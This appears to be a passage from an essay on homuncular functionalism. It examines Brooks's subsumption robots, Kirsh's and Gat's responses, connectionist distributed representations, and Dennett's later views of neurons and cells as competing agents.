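The full network had 57 machines and could follow a person who walked slowly. A single machine turned the robot toward movement detected by the infrared sensors, by shortening the backward swing of the legs on that side. The machines in the legs had no information about people.

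### A rival to homunculi, or more of them?

Brooks seems to offer an alternative to homuncular explanation. Dennett's committee consists of specialists, and the one that tells subjects from predicates would be useless without the others. But the bottom layer of Brooks's robot Allen would still get out of people's way if he removed everything above it. Allen also has no central planner for its layers to serve.

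But Brooks still explains how Allen crosses a room by dividing the robot into parts with simpler jobs. Within a layer, he even divides it by function. Level 0 has a short chain from perception to action, in which one machine makes a small map of the obstacles, Feelforce combines their effects into a single repulsive force and Runaway responds. Brooks accepted that he had to divide each layer in the traditional way "to some extent", but wrote that his approach differed because no single division had to cover everything the robot sensed and did.

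Brooks also described his machines as little agents. Whenlook "decides" when to look for a corridor, and Collide does not "know or care" whether the robot is moving. Dennett would call these descriptions loans of intelligence, but Brooks immediately accounted for them by listing each machine's states and connections. In the robots Tom and Jerry, chasing a moving object breaks down in very few steps into gates like those in Block's adder. The robots therefore meet Dennett's requirement that the last parts need no intelligence.

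Brooks's layers are not levels in Dennett's sense, however, because Allen's exploring layer is not made up of its wandering layer, but sits beside it and sometimes overrides it. All the layers belong to the first round of division. By Cummins's measures that round explains rather little, since the ability to explore a room without hitting things is not very different from the two abilities it is divided into, exploring and avoiding obstacles. The second round, which divides a layer into machines that add forces or swing a leg, explains much more.

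Herbert is a bigger problem for homuncular functionalists, because it shows how easily they could choose the wrong parts. It had no map and kept no information for longer than three seconds, yet to an observer it seemed to plan its route and remember the way home. It followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding a can. A theorist who asked what abilities the job requires would probably have given Herbert a mapmaker and a planner, which would have been sensible but wrong. Cummins had asked for independent evidence of subcapacities, and Herbert is a good example of why we need it.

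The lack of a central planner also has a drawback. When two layers conflict, the wiring determines which one controls the robot. This avoids a regress of deciders, but Brooks chose the wiring, having worked out in advance that a robot with somewhere to go should steer round a box instead of fleeing from it. The robots could handle arrangements of furniture that nobody had foreseen, so they are very different from Block's jukebox, but some of the good sense in their behaviour still came from their designer.

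### Kirsh: how far can an earwig get?

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asked how much of human activity could work like this. He read Brooks as claiming that about 97% of it needs no concepts. To have a concept in Kirsh's sense, a creature must be able to pick out a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it. Someone with the concept of red can look at a green door and think of painting it red.

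Kirsh thought people could do a surprising amount without concepts. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is perceptually hard but takes little reasoning. A piece that fits now will never cause trouble later, so the player doesn't have to think ahead. If she can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap, she can try one, and the way it fails to fit will show her what to look for.

Other activities depend on things that nobody can see at the time. To make tea for guests, you have to know how many are coming, put out enough cups, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. You may also have to predict what another person will do, or follow advice given from someone else's point of view.

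Kirsh also doubted that the robots could handle new cases. A robot hand that finds soda cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny circle will not find a coffee cup. An engineer can add a layer for cups, and another for the next object, but a creature that represents shape and weight can treat cans and cups alike. Kirsh made a similar argument about recovering from failure. When the standard fixes don't work, a radio repairman can use his knowledge of how a radio works to find the fault, but a robot that falls back on a simpler behaviour has only a few things to try. If an engineer wired in a separate response to every possible fault, the engineer would be doing the thinking for the robot.

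One defence of Brooks is that concepts are too slow for most of what we do. Kirsh answered that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second, and surely uses concepts to do it. His reply is strong, but it shows only that concepts can be fast, not that we use them for activities such as climbing stairs.

Brooks had already answered critics who said there were things his approach could never do. Nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, he wrote, and it is just as unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He wanted the same freedom to work step by step that other researchers had. This is a reasonable defence of his research, but he also believed he had found the foundation of all intelligence, and to support that belief he needed a reason to think the later steps would work.

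Brooks argued from evolution that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. But the same dates would also fit if symbols were a rare invention that sped up everything that followed. Brooks mentioned this possibility and replied that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his, which was true of moving around a laboratory. Kirsh thought language had sped things up, because people could store what they learned and pass it on.

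Brooks had better evidence in Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric built. Toto followed walls and corridors, and whenever it came to a new landmark, an unused group of machines began to represent that place and linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When a person pressed a button to choose a goal, activity spread from the goal through the links and determined which way Toto went at each landmark. So a robot of this kind can remember places that are out of sight and find its way back to them without a central map that some other part has to read. In this respect Kirsh underestimated the approach. But Toto could use its map only to get to places, and Kirsh was asking for knowledge that a creature can use for any purpose. The need for such knowledge is also what made central cognition so hard for Fodor to explain.

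Brooks later echoed Kirsh's title in *From earwigs to humans* (1997). In 1998, Gat mentioned an even more ambitious robot called Cog but knew of no published results from it.

### The planner comes back

According to Gat, subsumption robots moved quickly around the laboratory while robots of the older kind were still planning. But he thinks Herbert marked the limit of the approach, and that no later subsumption robot matched it. He quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that the layers were not independent enough. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one, and that the same scene may require different actions in different contexts, which makes it hard for behaviours to communicate only through the world.

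Two robots from around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, kept the layers but connected them differently. A higher layer gave a lower one input or advice instead of overriding its results. Both robots fetched small objects dozens of times without failing, though their task was easier than Herbert's. However, giving them a different task required rewriting the program.

At least three groups then arrived at much the same solution, and by 1998 Gat considered it the standard design. It has three parts:

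- a controller, which links sensors to motors and remembers almost nothing,
- a sequencer, which chooses what the controller should do next and keeps track of what has happened so far, and
- a deliberator, which does slow work such as planning.

Gat explains this division by how each part uses memory. Brooks avoided stored information because it can go out of date, but it is useful when, for example, a robot's sonar suddenly stops detecting a wall that was there a moment ago. The controller therefore uses only current information, the sequencer also uses information about the past, and only the deliberator makes predictions. In Gat's own version, the sequencer determines when the planner runs, so the design includes a planner again but no longer gives it overall control.

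This compromise accommodates both Brooks, who was right that a robot should not have to consult a model of the world before it stops at a wall, and Kirsh, who was right that some tasks require looking ahead. It also means that homuncular functionalism can combine division by behaviour and division by function in one explanation.

Some recent robots similarly combine fast and slow control, but learn both. GR00T N1, Nvidia's 2025 model for humanoid robots, has one network that interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions, and a faster one that turns the result into movements. Its engineers chose these two parts and trained them together, but they did not assign jobs to the units inside, whereas Brooks gave a job to each of Genghis's 57 machines.

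## Connectionist networks and units without an interpretable job, 1978–1993

While Brooks was designing his robots machine by machine, psychologists and computer scientists were building networks without assigning jobs to the parts. They chose the number of units and how to connect them, and left the rest to training. Anyone who looked in a trained network for a planner or a recogniser might find only units that responded slightly to almost every input.

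### How a small network computes and learns

Connectionists hope to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. These networks consist of units, which stand in for neurons, and weights, which measure how strongly one unit affects another. The best-known version of connectionism in the 1980s was parallel distributed processing, or PDP.

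A unit only multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and turns on if the total is high enough. No single unit can do the job of the exclusive-or gate in Block's adder, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but three units together can. Two of them are "hidden" units, which lie between the inputs and the output. Both add up the inputs, but the first turns on at a total of 0.5 and the second only at 1.5. The output unit receives the first one's signal with a weight of 1 and the second one's with a weight of −1, and turns on at 0.5. If one input is on, only the first hidden unit turns on, so the output turns on. If both inputs are on, both hidden units turn on, their signals cancel and the output stays off.

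These hidden units are good homunculi. One detects that at least one input is on, and the other detects that both are. But a person chose the weights, so we would expect to be able to say what the units do.

Training finds the weights automatically. Suppose a unit outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.6. If it should be 1, the error is 0.4, and a simple learning rule might raise each weight by a quarter of the error, or 0.1. The output is then 0.8, and after another round it is 0.9.

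Hidden units need a more elaborate rule, because nobody knows in advance what they should do. The usual rule, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trainer supplies only inputs and correct outputs. In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky wrote that the network itself "decides" what its hidden units compute. The word is figurative, since what they compute results from many small adjustments to the weights.

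### What makes a representation distributed

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to use one unit for each thing. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation and point out that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains. Connectionists generally preferred distributed representations, but they defined the term in different ways. The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed their definitions in 1991, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes three of them.

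On the weakest definition, a representation is distributed if it is spread over many units. This spreading explains why a network can lose a unit without losing a whole memory, but the definition doesn't distinguish networks from much else, since a picture is also spread out.

In coarse coding, each unit responds to a wide range of things, and the ranges overlap. For instance, if one unit responds to anything between 0 and 6 centimetres away and another to anything between 4 and 10, an object that turns on both must be between 4 and 6 centimetres away. Together, the two units locate the object more precisely than either could alone.

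Van Gelder himself chose superposition, in which the same units or weights represent several things at once. Superposition comes in degrees, because two items may share all or only some of their units or weights. In a fully distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

A unit with two inputs is enough to show how this works. Let the pattern for a dog be 1 on both inputs, and the pattern for a cat be 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The unit should give 3 for a dog and 1 for a cat (how loud each animal is, say). Weights of 2 and 1 do this:

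- dog: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
- cat: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

Neither weight is about dogs and neither is about cats. If we raise the first weight from 2 to 2.5, both animals get louder.

Using the same units to store many memories has drawbacks. A Hopfield network, which stores memories as patterns over all its units, can hold fewer than a fifth as many memories as it has units. When a network learns something new, it also tends to lose what it learned before unless someone keeps retraining it on the old material. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) attributes this forgetting directly to the overlap between representations.

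Superposition is the definition that causes trouble for homuncular functionalists. It doesn't matter much if a homunculus is spread out. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, notes that a company's purchasing department might have people all over the building, and we could still explain the company by what that department does. But suppose everyone worked for every department, and each phone call helped with purchasing, payroll and advertising at once. A list of what one employee contributed to would then include everything the company did, and would be the same for every employee. If the units of a network are like this, there may be no subcapacities to assign to them.

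### Systems that come apart and systems that don't

Some things can't be explained by giving their parts different jobs. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, Haugeland (1978) compared the kind of explanation that cognitive psychologists were offering with other kinds. Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, reports that Haugeland distinguished three kinds. The first is explanation by law, which Cummins had also described. The second, which Haugeland called morphological, appeals to a structure whose parts don't have different jobs. For example, an eggshell is hard to crush from its ends because its shape spreads the pressure, and every bit of the shell does the same thing. The third, which the psychologists used, is "systematic" explanation. It explains a car engine by describing what the carburettor, the cylinders and the radiator each do and how they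 depend on one another.

In a systematic explanation of a mind, the parts would be what Haugeland called intentional black boxes. McClamrock's example is a chess machine with one box that generates moves, one that evaluates them and one that decides when a move is good enough. The boxes affect one another only through a limited set of messages. An arithmetic routine that multiplies 24 by 19, for instance, has to receive those two numbers but not the purpose of the calculation. So we can look for the boundaries at bottlenecks, where much less information passes between boxes than each box uses internally.

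A hologram has no such boundaries, and Haugeland used it as an example of a system we can't explain by how its parts interact. The hologram is a photographic plate that records how light from an object interferes with another beam of light. Light from the whole object reaches every region of the plate, so if you break the plate in half, each half still shows the whole object, only less clearly.

Most systems lie somewhere between an engine and a hologram, and Herbert Simon had already offered a way to measure where. In 1962, Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. These are his figures for how readily heat flows between five of the cubicles, three in room A and two in room B, with 0 where two cubicles share no wall:

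| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

If we count each pair once, the links within rooms add up to 300 and the links between rooms to only 6. Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and those in room B at 25 and 35. After a few hours, room A will be at about 20 degrees throughout and room B at about 30. Both will reach 24 only after several days. We can therefore ignore room B when predicting room A's temperatures this afternoon, and we need only one thermometer in each room to predict temperatures over the week.

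If every cubicle instead exchanged heat with every other at a rate of 50, the same division would leave 300 of the 500 units of linkage between the groups, as would any other division into groups of three and two. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny minority of all conceivable systems, but common in nature. He also warned that important systems without this structure might "escape our observation and our understanding". He left open whether we understand the world because it has this structure, or only notice the parts that do.

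A network in which every unit affects every unit in the next layer looks much more like the second building. That isn't conclusive, though, because the result depends on what we count as the parts. In the unit that scores dogs and cats, we can split the weights 2 and 1 into a dog contribution of 1.5 and 1.5 and a cat contribution of 0.5 and −0.5. The dog contribution alone gives 3 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and the cat contribution gives 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The two weights are thoroughly mixed, yet these two contributions don't interact at all. (Researchers now look for such contributions in trained networks, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers it necessary to split representations into independent components.)

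In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson study how biologists have coped with systems of varying difficulty. They separate two steps that scientists often take together. Decomposition distinguishes the components of a system, and localisation assigns particular functions to particular structures. Both are rules of thumb that can fail. In what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems, the parts influence one another so much that nobody could learn what a part does in the system by studying it alone. They also devote a chapter to connectionist networks, in which a unit's contribution need not be a recognisable step in the task. Scientists who assume too early that each function has its own place may therefore find places for functions that don't exist. A theorist might have made this mistake with Herbert by locating a map in it, when it had none.

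Van Gelder thinks systematic explanation helps little with networks, because their parts are so numerous and similar. He recommends what he calls dynamical explanation. If a network has 100 units, its state at any moment is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, and its processing is a path through that space. We explain what the network does by describing where the paths lead. One network of the time learned to produce the past tense of English verbs, and it also got right some irregular verbs it had not been trained on, such as "bid". Van Gelder's explanation is that the input for "bid" lies close to the inputs for other irregular verbs, and the network sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs.

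This explanation mentions no parts. Van Gelder points out that the quantities in a dynamical explanation are often like an engine's revs per minute, which, unlike a carburettor, a mechanic can't take out. It is still a real explanation, since we can use it to predict which new verbs the network should get right and which it should get wrong. But it leaves out how the network came to treat those verbs alike. Homuncular functionalists were asking why a system follows these paths rather than others, and Van Gelder accepts that answering this may take a further explanation, presumably a systematic one.

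### Symbols, subsymbols and beliefs

Connectionists and their critics disagreed about what networks meant for the levels of explanation above their units. Smolensky thought that the units code features too fine for ordinary words. He called these subsymbols, because a concept that a traditional theorist would represent with one symbol is a pattern over many of them. In his best-known example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves features like hot brown liquid, a burnt smell and liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee leaves features that include dry grains but not porcelain. So the network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns, rather than a single pattern that stays the same in every thought about coffee.

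On Smolensky's view, exact rules apply only to the units. Rules about coffee, cups and the like are approximations, as Newton's laws are to quantum mechanics. If he is right, a homuncular functionalist can still describe a network as if it had a part that recognised cups, but the description will sometimes be wrong even when the network is working properly. It can still be useful, just as Newton's laws are useful for designing bridges.

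Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks are the wrong place to look for psychology at all. Their main argument is about what they call systematicity:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. If thoughts consist of symbols, this is easy to explain. Both thoughts use the same three symbols and the same rule for combining them, so whoever can form one can form the other.
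3. Nothing about connectionist networks in general guarantees it. One could build a network that represents the first thought and not the second.
4. So a network either has a design that makes it handle symbols, or leaves systematicity unexplained. In the first case the symbols explain the thinking, and the network only shows how a brain might implement them.

The first outcome would suit homuncular functionalists well, because a network that implements a symbolic program has all the levels of that program, and its units are just another way to build the gates.

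In a chapter about connectionism, Dennett denies the first step. A monkey may well believe that a lion wants to eat it, but there is no reason to suppose it could also think of wanting to eat the lion. He suggests that systematic thought is largely a product of language, which people acquired late and added to much older abilities. The monkey is a good counterexample to a claim about all thinkers, but it helps less with people, whose thoughts are systematic whatever the reason. Dennett accepts that some human thinking needs a symbolic level built on top of the network.

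The third step is true but weaker than it sounds, because training can make a network systematic even though networks don't have to be. Large language models are trained networks, and they reliably identify who loves whom in ordinary sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a model has learned to implement a symbolic design, and they may be right. That depends on what goes on inside the model, which we can't determine just from the fact that it consists of units and weights.

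William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion in 1990. They trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 68 weights, and all 16 judgements depend on the same weights. They then trained another network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", and its weights were different throughout.

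We usually think of beliefs as separate from one another. If a man goes to the kitchen believing both that there is cake in it and that he left his phone there, we assume that there is a fact about which belief made him go, and that he could forget about the phone and still remember the cake. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that in a network like theirs it makes no sense to ask which stored statement produced an answer, because the whole set of weights produces every answer. If the brain stores information in the same way, they concluded, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

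But a shared set of weights can still contain separate contributions. In the example of the dogs and cats, it makes sense to say that the cat contribution, and not the dog contribution, produced the answer 1. That example is unusually simple, because the two patterns don't overlap and the unit only adds. In a network with hidden units, the contributions may interact, and there may be no unique way to separate them. So Ramsey, Stich and Garon showed that we can't read off a network's beliefs from its individual weights, but they didn't rule out reading them off from something else.

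Their argument threatens Lycan's view more than Dennett's. Dennett applies the intentional stance to the whole person, and it can work however the brain stores information. Lycan says that a belief is a state of a subsystem, so he needs subsystems that can change their states one at a time.

### Lycan's departments and Dennett's party

Lycan took up the subject in *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991). The theory in his earlier book, *Consciousness*, already contains the materials for a reply. A network's units are only one of his many levels, and the homunculi above them need not be single units, or even separate groups of units. A homunculus is whatever does a certain job. If a pattern of activity across a thousand units detects damage, that pattern can be the damage detector, and the same units can help make up other detectors.

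This keeps the theory consistent with connectionism but makes it harder to test. When each department had its own units, we could check whether a department existed by looking for those units. If any pattern over any units can be a department, we need another way to tell real departments from those we have merely read into the activity, which was Searle's complaint about zeros and ones. Lycan's appeal to natural selection might help. Training keeps the changes that reduce error, so a pattern that exists because it reduced error has a purpose in much the same sense as a heart, even if no one has a word for what the pattern does.

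Dennett's answer, in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett 1989), changes his earlier picture more. He still thinks that the pyramid of homunculi "has many virtues", but he accepts a criticism from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. When a programmer divides a task from the top down, every homunculus has a necessary job. Such efficiency requires someone to foresee every task the system will face, so the design takes too much intelligence, even if the lowest parts have none. In the terms Dennett used in the 1970s, the theory still borrows intelligence, but for the designer instead of the parts.

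Dennett compares two ways to staff an organisation. A university defines its posts and then fills them, from the provost down through the deans and department chairs to the teaching assistants. The alternative is like a party where the organisers can't see very far ahead and give whoever turns up something that seems worth doing. Natural selection works in the second way, and Dennett expects that learning does too. In nature, time is much scarcer than material, so it is worth adding many parts even though only some will ever matter much. We should therefore expect a brain to contain some parts with a clear job, some with several small jobs and some with none. Simon had argued that evolution favours hierarchies, because complex things evolve faster when they are built from stable, simpler ones. The two views are compatible, since a hierarchy can include many parts that do little or nothing.

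Dennett also has a new answer to Ryle's question about rules. He describes a case between planets, which follow the laws of motion without consulting them, and a clerk, who consults his book of rules. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics because selection has favoured wings that do, although the bird contains no statement of those principles. Similarly, a system that designs itself may come to follow a sensible rule that is not written down in it. This seems to describe Harman's cyclist better than either alternative. The child has no pamphlet on mechanics, but unlike a falling boulder, she moves as she does because other movements made her fall off.

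Dennett's main example is a network that tells dogs from cats. One hidden unit is always on for dogs and never, or only weakly, on for cats. The other hidden units turn on and off with no obvious pattern. If we disable the dog unit, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before, but if we disable the other units instead, it fails. The network therefore relies mainly on the units that look like noise, rather than on the one that looks like its symbol for a dog. Dennett doesn't cite an experiment for this, but it is easy to build a small network that behaves as he describes. In the one below, each hidden unit sends a signal of 1 or 0, and the output unit signals "dog" if it receives a total of at least 1.5.

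| Animal | Dog unit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Total without dog unit | Dog unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Terrier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Siamese cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persian cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tabby cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The complete network labels all six animals correctly. It still does so without the dog unit, but the gap between the totals for dogs and cats shrinks from 2 to 1, so a little interference in the signals would cause more mistakes. With only the dog unit, no total reaches 1.5, so the network labels every animal a cat.

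Unit 1 responds to beagles, terriers and Siamese cats but not to poodles, so it would be hard to guess that it helps to detect dogs. Used alone as a dog detector, it would be right about four of the six animals. But every dog turns on two of the three noisy units and every cat turns on only one, so the number of active units always separates the dogs from the cats. A homuncular functionalist can therefore treat the group as one homunculus that detects dogs, a job none of the units has alone. That homunculus can be divided, as homuncular functionalists propose, into three unreliable detectors and a part that adds up their outputs.

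The example also shows that we have to be careful when interpreting the effects of disabling a unit. The dog unit fails on its own because the output unit requires a total input of 1.5. If we lowered that threshold to 0.5, the dog unit alone could be enough. The failure therefore shows only that the rest of the network doesn't rely on the dog unit alone, not that the unit carries too little information about dogs. Dennett is right that it isn't *the* dog symbol, but it does represent dogs if anything in the network does.

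Finding such groups is much harder than finding a dog unit. A network with 1,000 hidden units contains about 166 million groups of three. Most of these groups do nothing interesting together, and a single unit may belong to many of the groups that do.

It is also uncertain how often networks turn out the way Dennett describes. LibreTexts reports a 2005 experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, determined how specialised each unit was, and then removed one unit at a time. Removing a more specialised unit caused more severe and specific damage, whereas Dennett's network works almost as well without its specialised unit. But a network with only 16 hidden units has few to spare, and Dennett was describing systems with many more parts than they need.

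## Dennett's revision: neurons that are not obedient clerks, 2008–2020

In 1989 Dennett gave up the idea that every homunculus has a necessary job. By 2008 he had also stopped believing that homunculi do their jobs obediently. When the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, Dennett replied that homuncular functionalism was still "basically right", but that he regretted using the words "committee" and "machine" for it.

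The word "committee" suggested an office where everyone reports to somebody and works toward the same goals. A computer is a bit like that, since its power supply gives each circuit all the electricity it needs and a scheduler determines which program runs next. Dennett now thought brain cells have to compete for what they need.

Dennett still thought that a machine could replace a neuron, but the word "machine" suggested standard parts, and the replacement would have to be very different from the parts of a computer. In *If Brains Are Computers, What Kind of Computers Are They?*, Dennett (2013) recalls talking to Brooks, who was building a computer out of old-fashioned switches as a hobby. Brooks found that the hardest task was making the parts enough alike for the computer to run well. The brain, however, works with about a hundred billion neurons, no two of which are the same.

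Dennett kept the rest of the theory. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, a later talk for Edge, he says that he still champions the view that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a laptop. He also still thought that the division ends in parts that need no intelligence, but he moved those parts inside the neuron. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), as quoted by Gessell and De Brigard, he calls a cell's motor proteins and microtubules "motiveless automata". (Motor proteins haul loads around the cell, and microtubules are the tracks they run on.) He wrote that neurons themselves are more enterprising than the "obedient clerks" he had once imagined.

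### What a neuron could want

According to Dennett, a neuron "wants" energy and raw materials, like any other cell. Its distant ancestors were single cells that survived on their own for about a billion years, and he suggested that neurons have kept some of those cells' abilities. He didn't mean that neurons are conscious, and wrote that if single neurons were, athlete's foot would be too.

Neuroscientists often call dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal, the currency of reward. Dennett wondered what neurons could buy with it. He noticed that neurons grow receptors in response to the signalling chemicals they receive, and concluded that they buy influence through connections to other neurons. A neuron that goes unused dies, and the body reuses its materials.

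In Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), Dennett describes mental control as a contest between processes that pull in opposite directions, and compares it to Selfridge's demons. No wise judge runs the contest or chooses the winner, which takes control for a while. In 2013 he had offered a similar answer to Fodor's problem of relevance. Words and other ideas compete for influence by recruiting coalitions of neurons, and the relevant ones tend to win although no neuron understands why. This account doesn't need an all-knowing dispatcher, but Dennett still has to explain why relevance, rather than just familiarity, helps an idea to win.

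Dennett also had to explain how people can plan if their brains have no boss. Termites build elaborate castles although each responds only to what is nearby, whereas the architect Antoni Gaudí designed a similar-looking church in Barcelona from the top down. Yet Gaudí's brain consisted of neurons that Dennett considered even more clueless than termites. He argued that people learn words and other thinking tools from one another, and that these organise the brain into a virtual machine, a machine that exists only as a program running on another one. A brain could therefore still acquire the orderly hierarchy proposed in the 1970s through learning.

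### How good is the biology?

Gessell and De Brigard list several discoveries that count against treating neurons as simple switches:

- Neurons can pass signals directly through links called gap junctions, as well as across synapses.
- They can release signalling chemicals into the space around them and so affect a whole circuit.
- A gene called *Arc* helps neurons send genetic messages to one another, which may let an inactive neuron change as if it had been active.
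- A single neuron seems able to carry signals about more than one stimulus by switching between patterns of activity.

These findings are good evidence that the old model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, leaves out a lot. They give little support to the idea that neurons have aims, because something can be complicated without having aims. A hurricane is far more complicated than a switch, but attributing desires to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

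Dennett had more relevant evidence in the way neurons change their connections. Films of neurons in a dish show them extending fine branches, which move around and then withdraw or connect. He also describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who mapped the areas of a monkey's brain that respond to each finger and then sewed two of the fingers together. When Merzenich mapped the brain again some weeks later, a single, smaller area responded to both fingers, and the leftover neurons had taken on other functions, which Dennett explained as "neurons looking for work".

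A much simpler rule can produce part of this result. Suppose a neuron has a connection of strength 0.9 from one finger and 0.1 from its neighbour. Whenever a connection carries a signal, its strength rises by 0.1, and then the neuron scales both strengths so that they add up to 1 again. Once the fingers are sewn together, every touch affects both. The first touch raises the strengths to 1.0 and 0.2, which scale to 0.83 and 0.17. After ten touches they are about 0.56 and 0.44, so the neuron responds almost equally to either finger. The connections compete, because one can gain only if the other loses, but neither they nor the neuron has to look for work. This rule doesn't explain why the area shrank, though a similar one might.

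The argument from ancestry is weaker still. Skin and liver cells descend from the same free-living cells, yet Dennett thought that most cells in the body were probably "willing slaves", so something else has to explain why neurons are different. In 2013 he suggested that some neurons may have gone feral, like escaped farm pigs that soon come to resemble wild boars. Human culture might have favoured brains whose neurons recovered some old independence, because ideas could compete more freely in such brains. He presented this as a possibility that might come to nothing and gave no evidence for it.

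Neurons can't be selfish in the way that bacteria are, either. They don't normally divide, so a neuron that benefited by harming the animal would leave no offspring like itself, and the animal might leave fewer. Dennett accepted that neurons, unlike cancer cells, cooperate well. In his market, therefore, natural selection has arranged things so that what benefits a neuron usually helps the animal.

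He also suspected that open-ended intelligence might require parts that compete to survive. In 2020 he told Tufts Now that deep learning was not producing anything that could carry on a real conversation and mean what it said. Large language models have since made the claim about conversation very hard to maintain. They run on chips whose parts are nearly identical and never short of power, which suggests that conversation doesn't require competing hardware parts, though it doesn't show how brains produce it. The stock market, Dennett's own example of a competitive system, also suggests that competition doesn't require such parts. Computers were already taking over from the traders, and they can compete fiercely for shares even though all their circuits are obedient.

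### A flatworm with two heads

*Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) extended the idea from neurons to living cells in general. Michael Levin is a biologist who studies how groups of cells build bodies. He and Dennett argued that biologists have been too cautious about describing cells as agents with agendas, much as behaviourists were too cautious about crediting people with beliefs.

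Levin describes one of his experiments in Challenger (2023), *Cognition all the way down*, an interview with both men. If you cut the head and tail off a planarian, a kind of flatworm, the middle piece grows a new head and tail in the right places and then stops. Levin's group found a pattern of voltages across the worm's cells that marks how many heads there should be, and where. They used drugs to change this pattern without changing the worm's genes. The worm still had one head, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads, and so did pieces of that worm when they cut it again later.

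Levin calls the pattern a memory of a goal because it specifies a body that doesn't exist yet. A reader of *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, complained that Levin and Dennett never define "goal". The experiment suggests a modest definition, under which a system has a goal if it keeps correcting its state until it matches a stored setting, and if changing the setting changes where it stops. A thermostat also meets this definition. Dennett would not have objected, since he never reserved the intentional stance for things that really have beliefs.

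But the worm is better evidence that groups of cells have goals than that single cells do. Levin stresses that no individual cell has the information about how many heads to grow. A homuncular functionalist would expect this, because on that view parts can together have an ability that each of them lacks. The worm gives little support to the idea that a single neuron has an agenda.

The essay also suggests ranking agents by the size of their goals, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) quotes. A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, while tissues, animals and swarms can pursue larger ones. Goal size alone can't supply the measure of intelligence that Dennett's hierarchy has always lacked, because a thermostat in a cathedral has a goal the size of the cathedral.

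Dennett didn't mean the essay's title to describe the regress that homuncular functionalism was supposed to stop, although it sounds that way. He tells Challenger that describing cells in mental terms gives a first idea of how they work, and that "in the end, we want to get to mechanism". The essay even calls the enzymes that proofread copies of DNA smart, but a chemist can explain how they do it. The wrong chemical letter fits badly, and the enzyme removes it. Calling the enzyme smart is a very small case of what Dennett earlier called a loan of intelligence, and the chemical explanation repays it.

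### Two hierarchies that may not meet

Gessell and De Brigard, two former students of Dennett's, thought that he had changed more than he realised. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive neuroscientists usually begin with a person's ability, such as memory. They divide it into simpler jobs, such as encoding and retrieving, and look for the parts of the brain that do them.
2. Dennett now holds that a neuron's behaviour is so complex that we may need the intentional stance to describe it.
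3. To take that stance towards something is to describe it by what matters to *it*. What matters to a neuron is staying alive and predicting the signals it will receive.
4. We could therefore also start with the neurons and work upwards. We might find that a small network predicts whether some property P is present, and that this network belongs to a larger one with a job of its own.
5. Nothing guarantees that P will appear anywhere in an analysis of memory that starts with the person.
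6. So the hierarchy built upwards may not match the one built downwards, and "encoder" and "retriever" may correspond to nothing in the brain.

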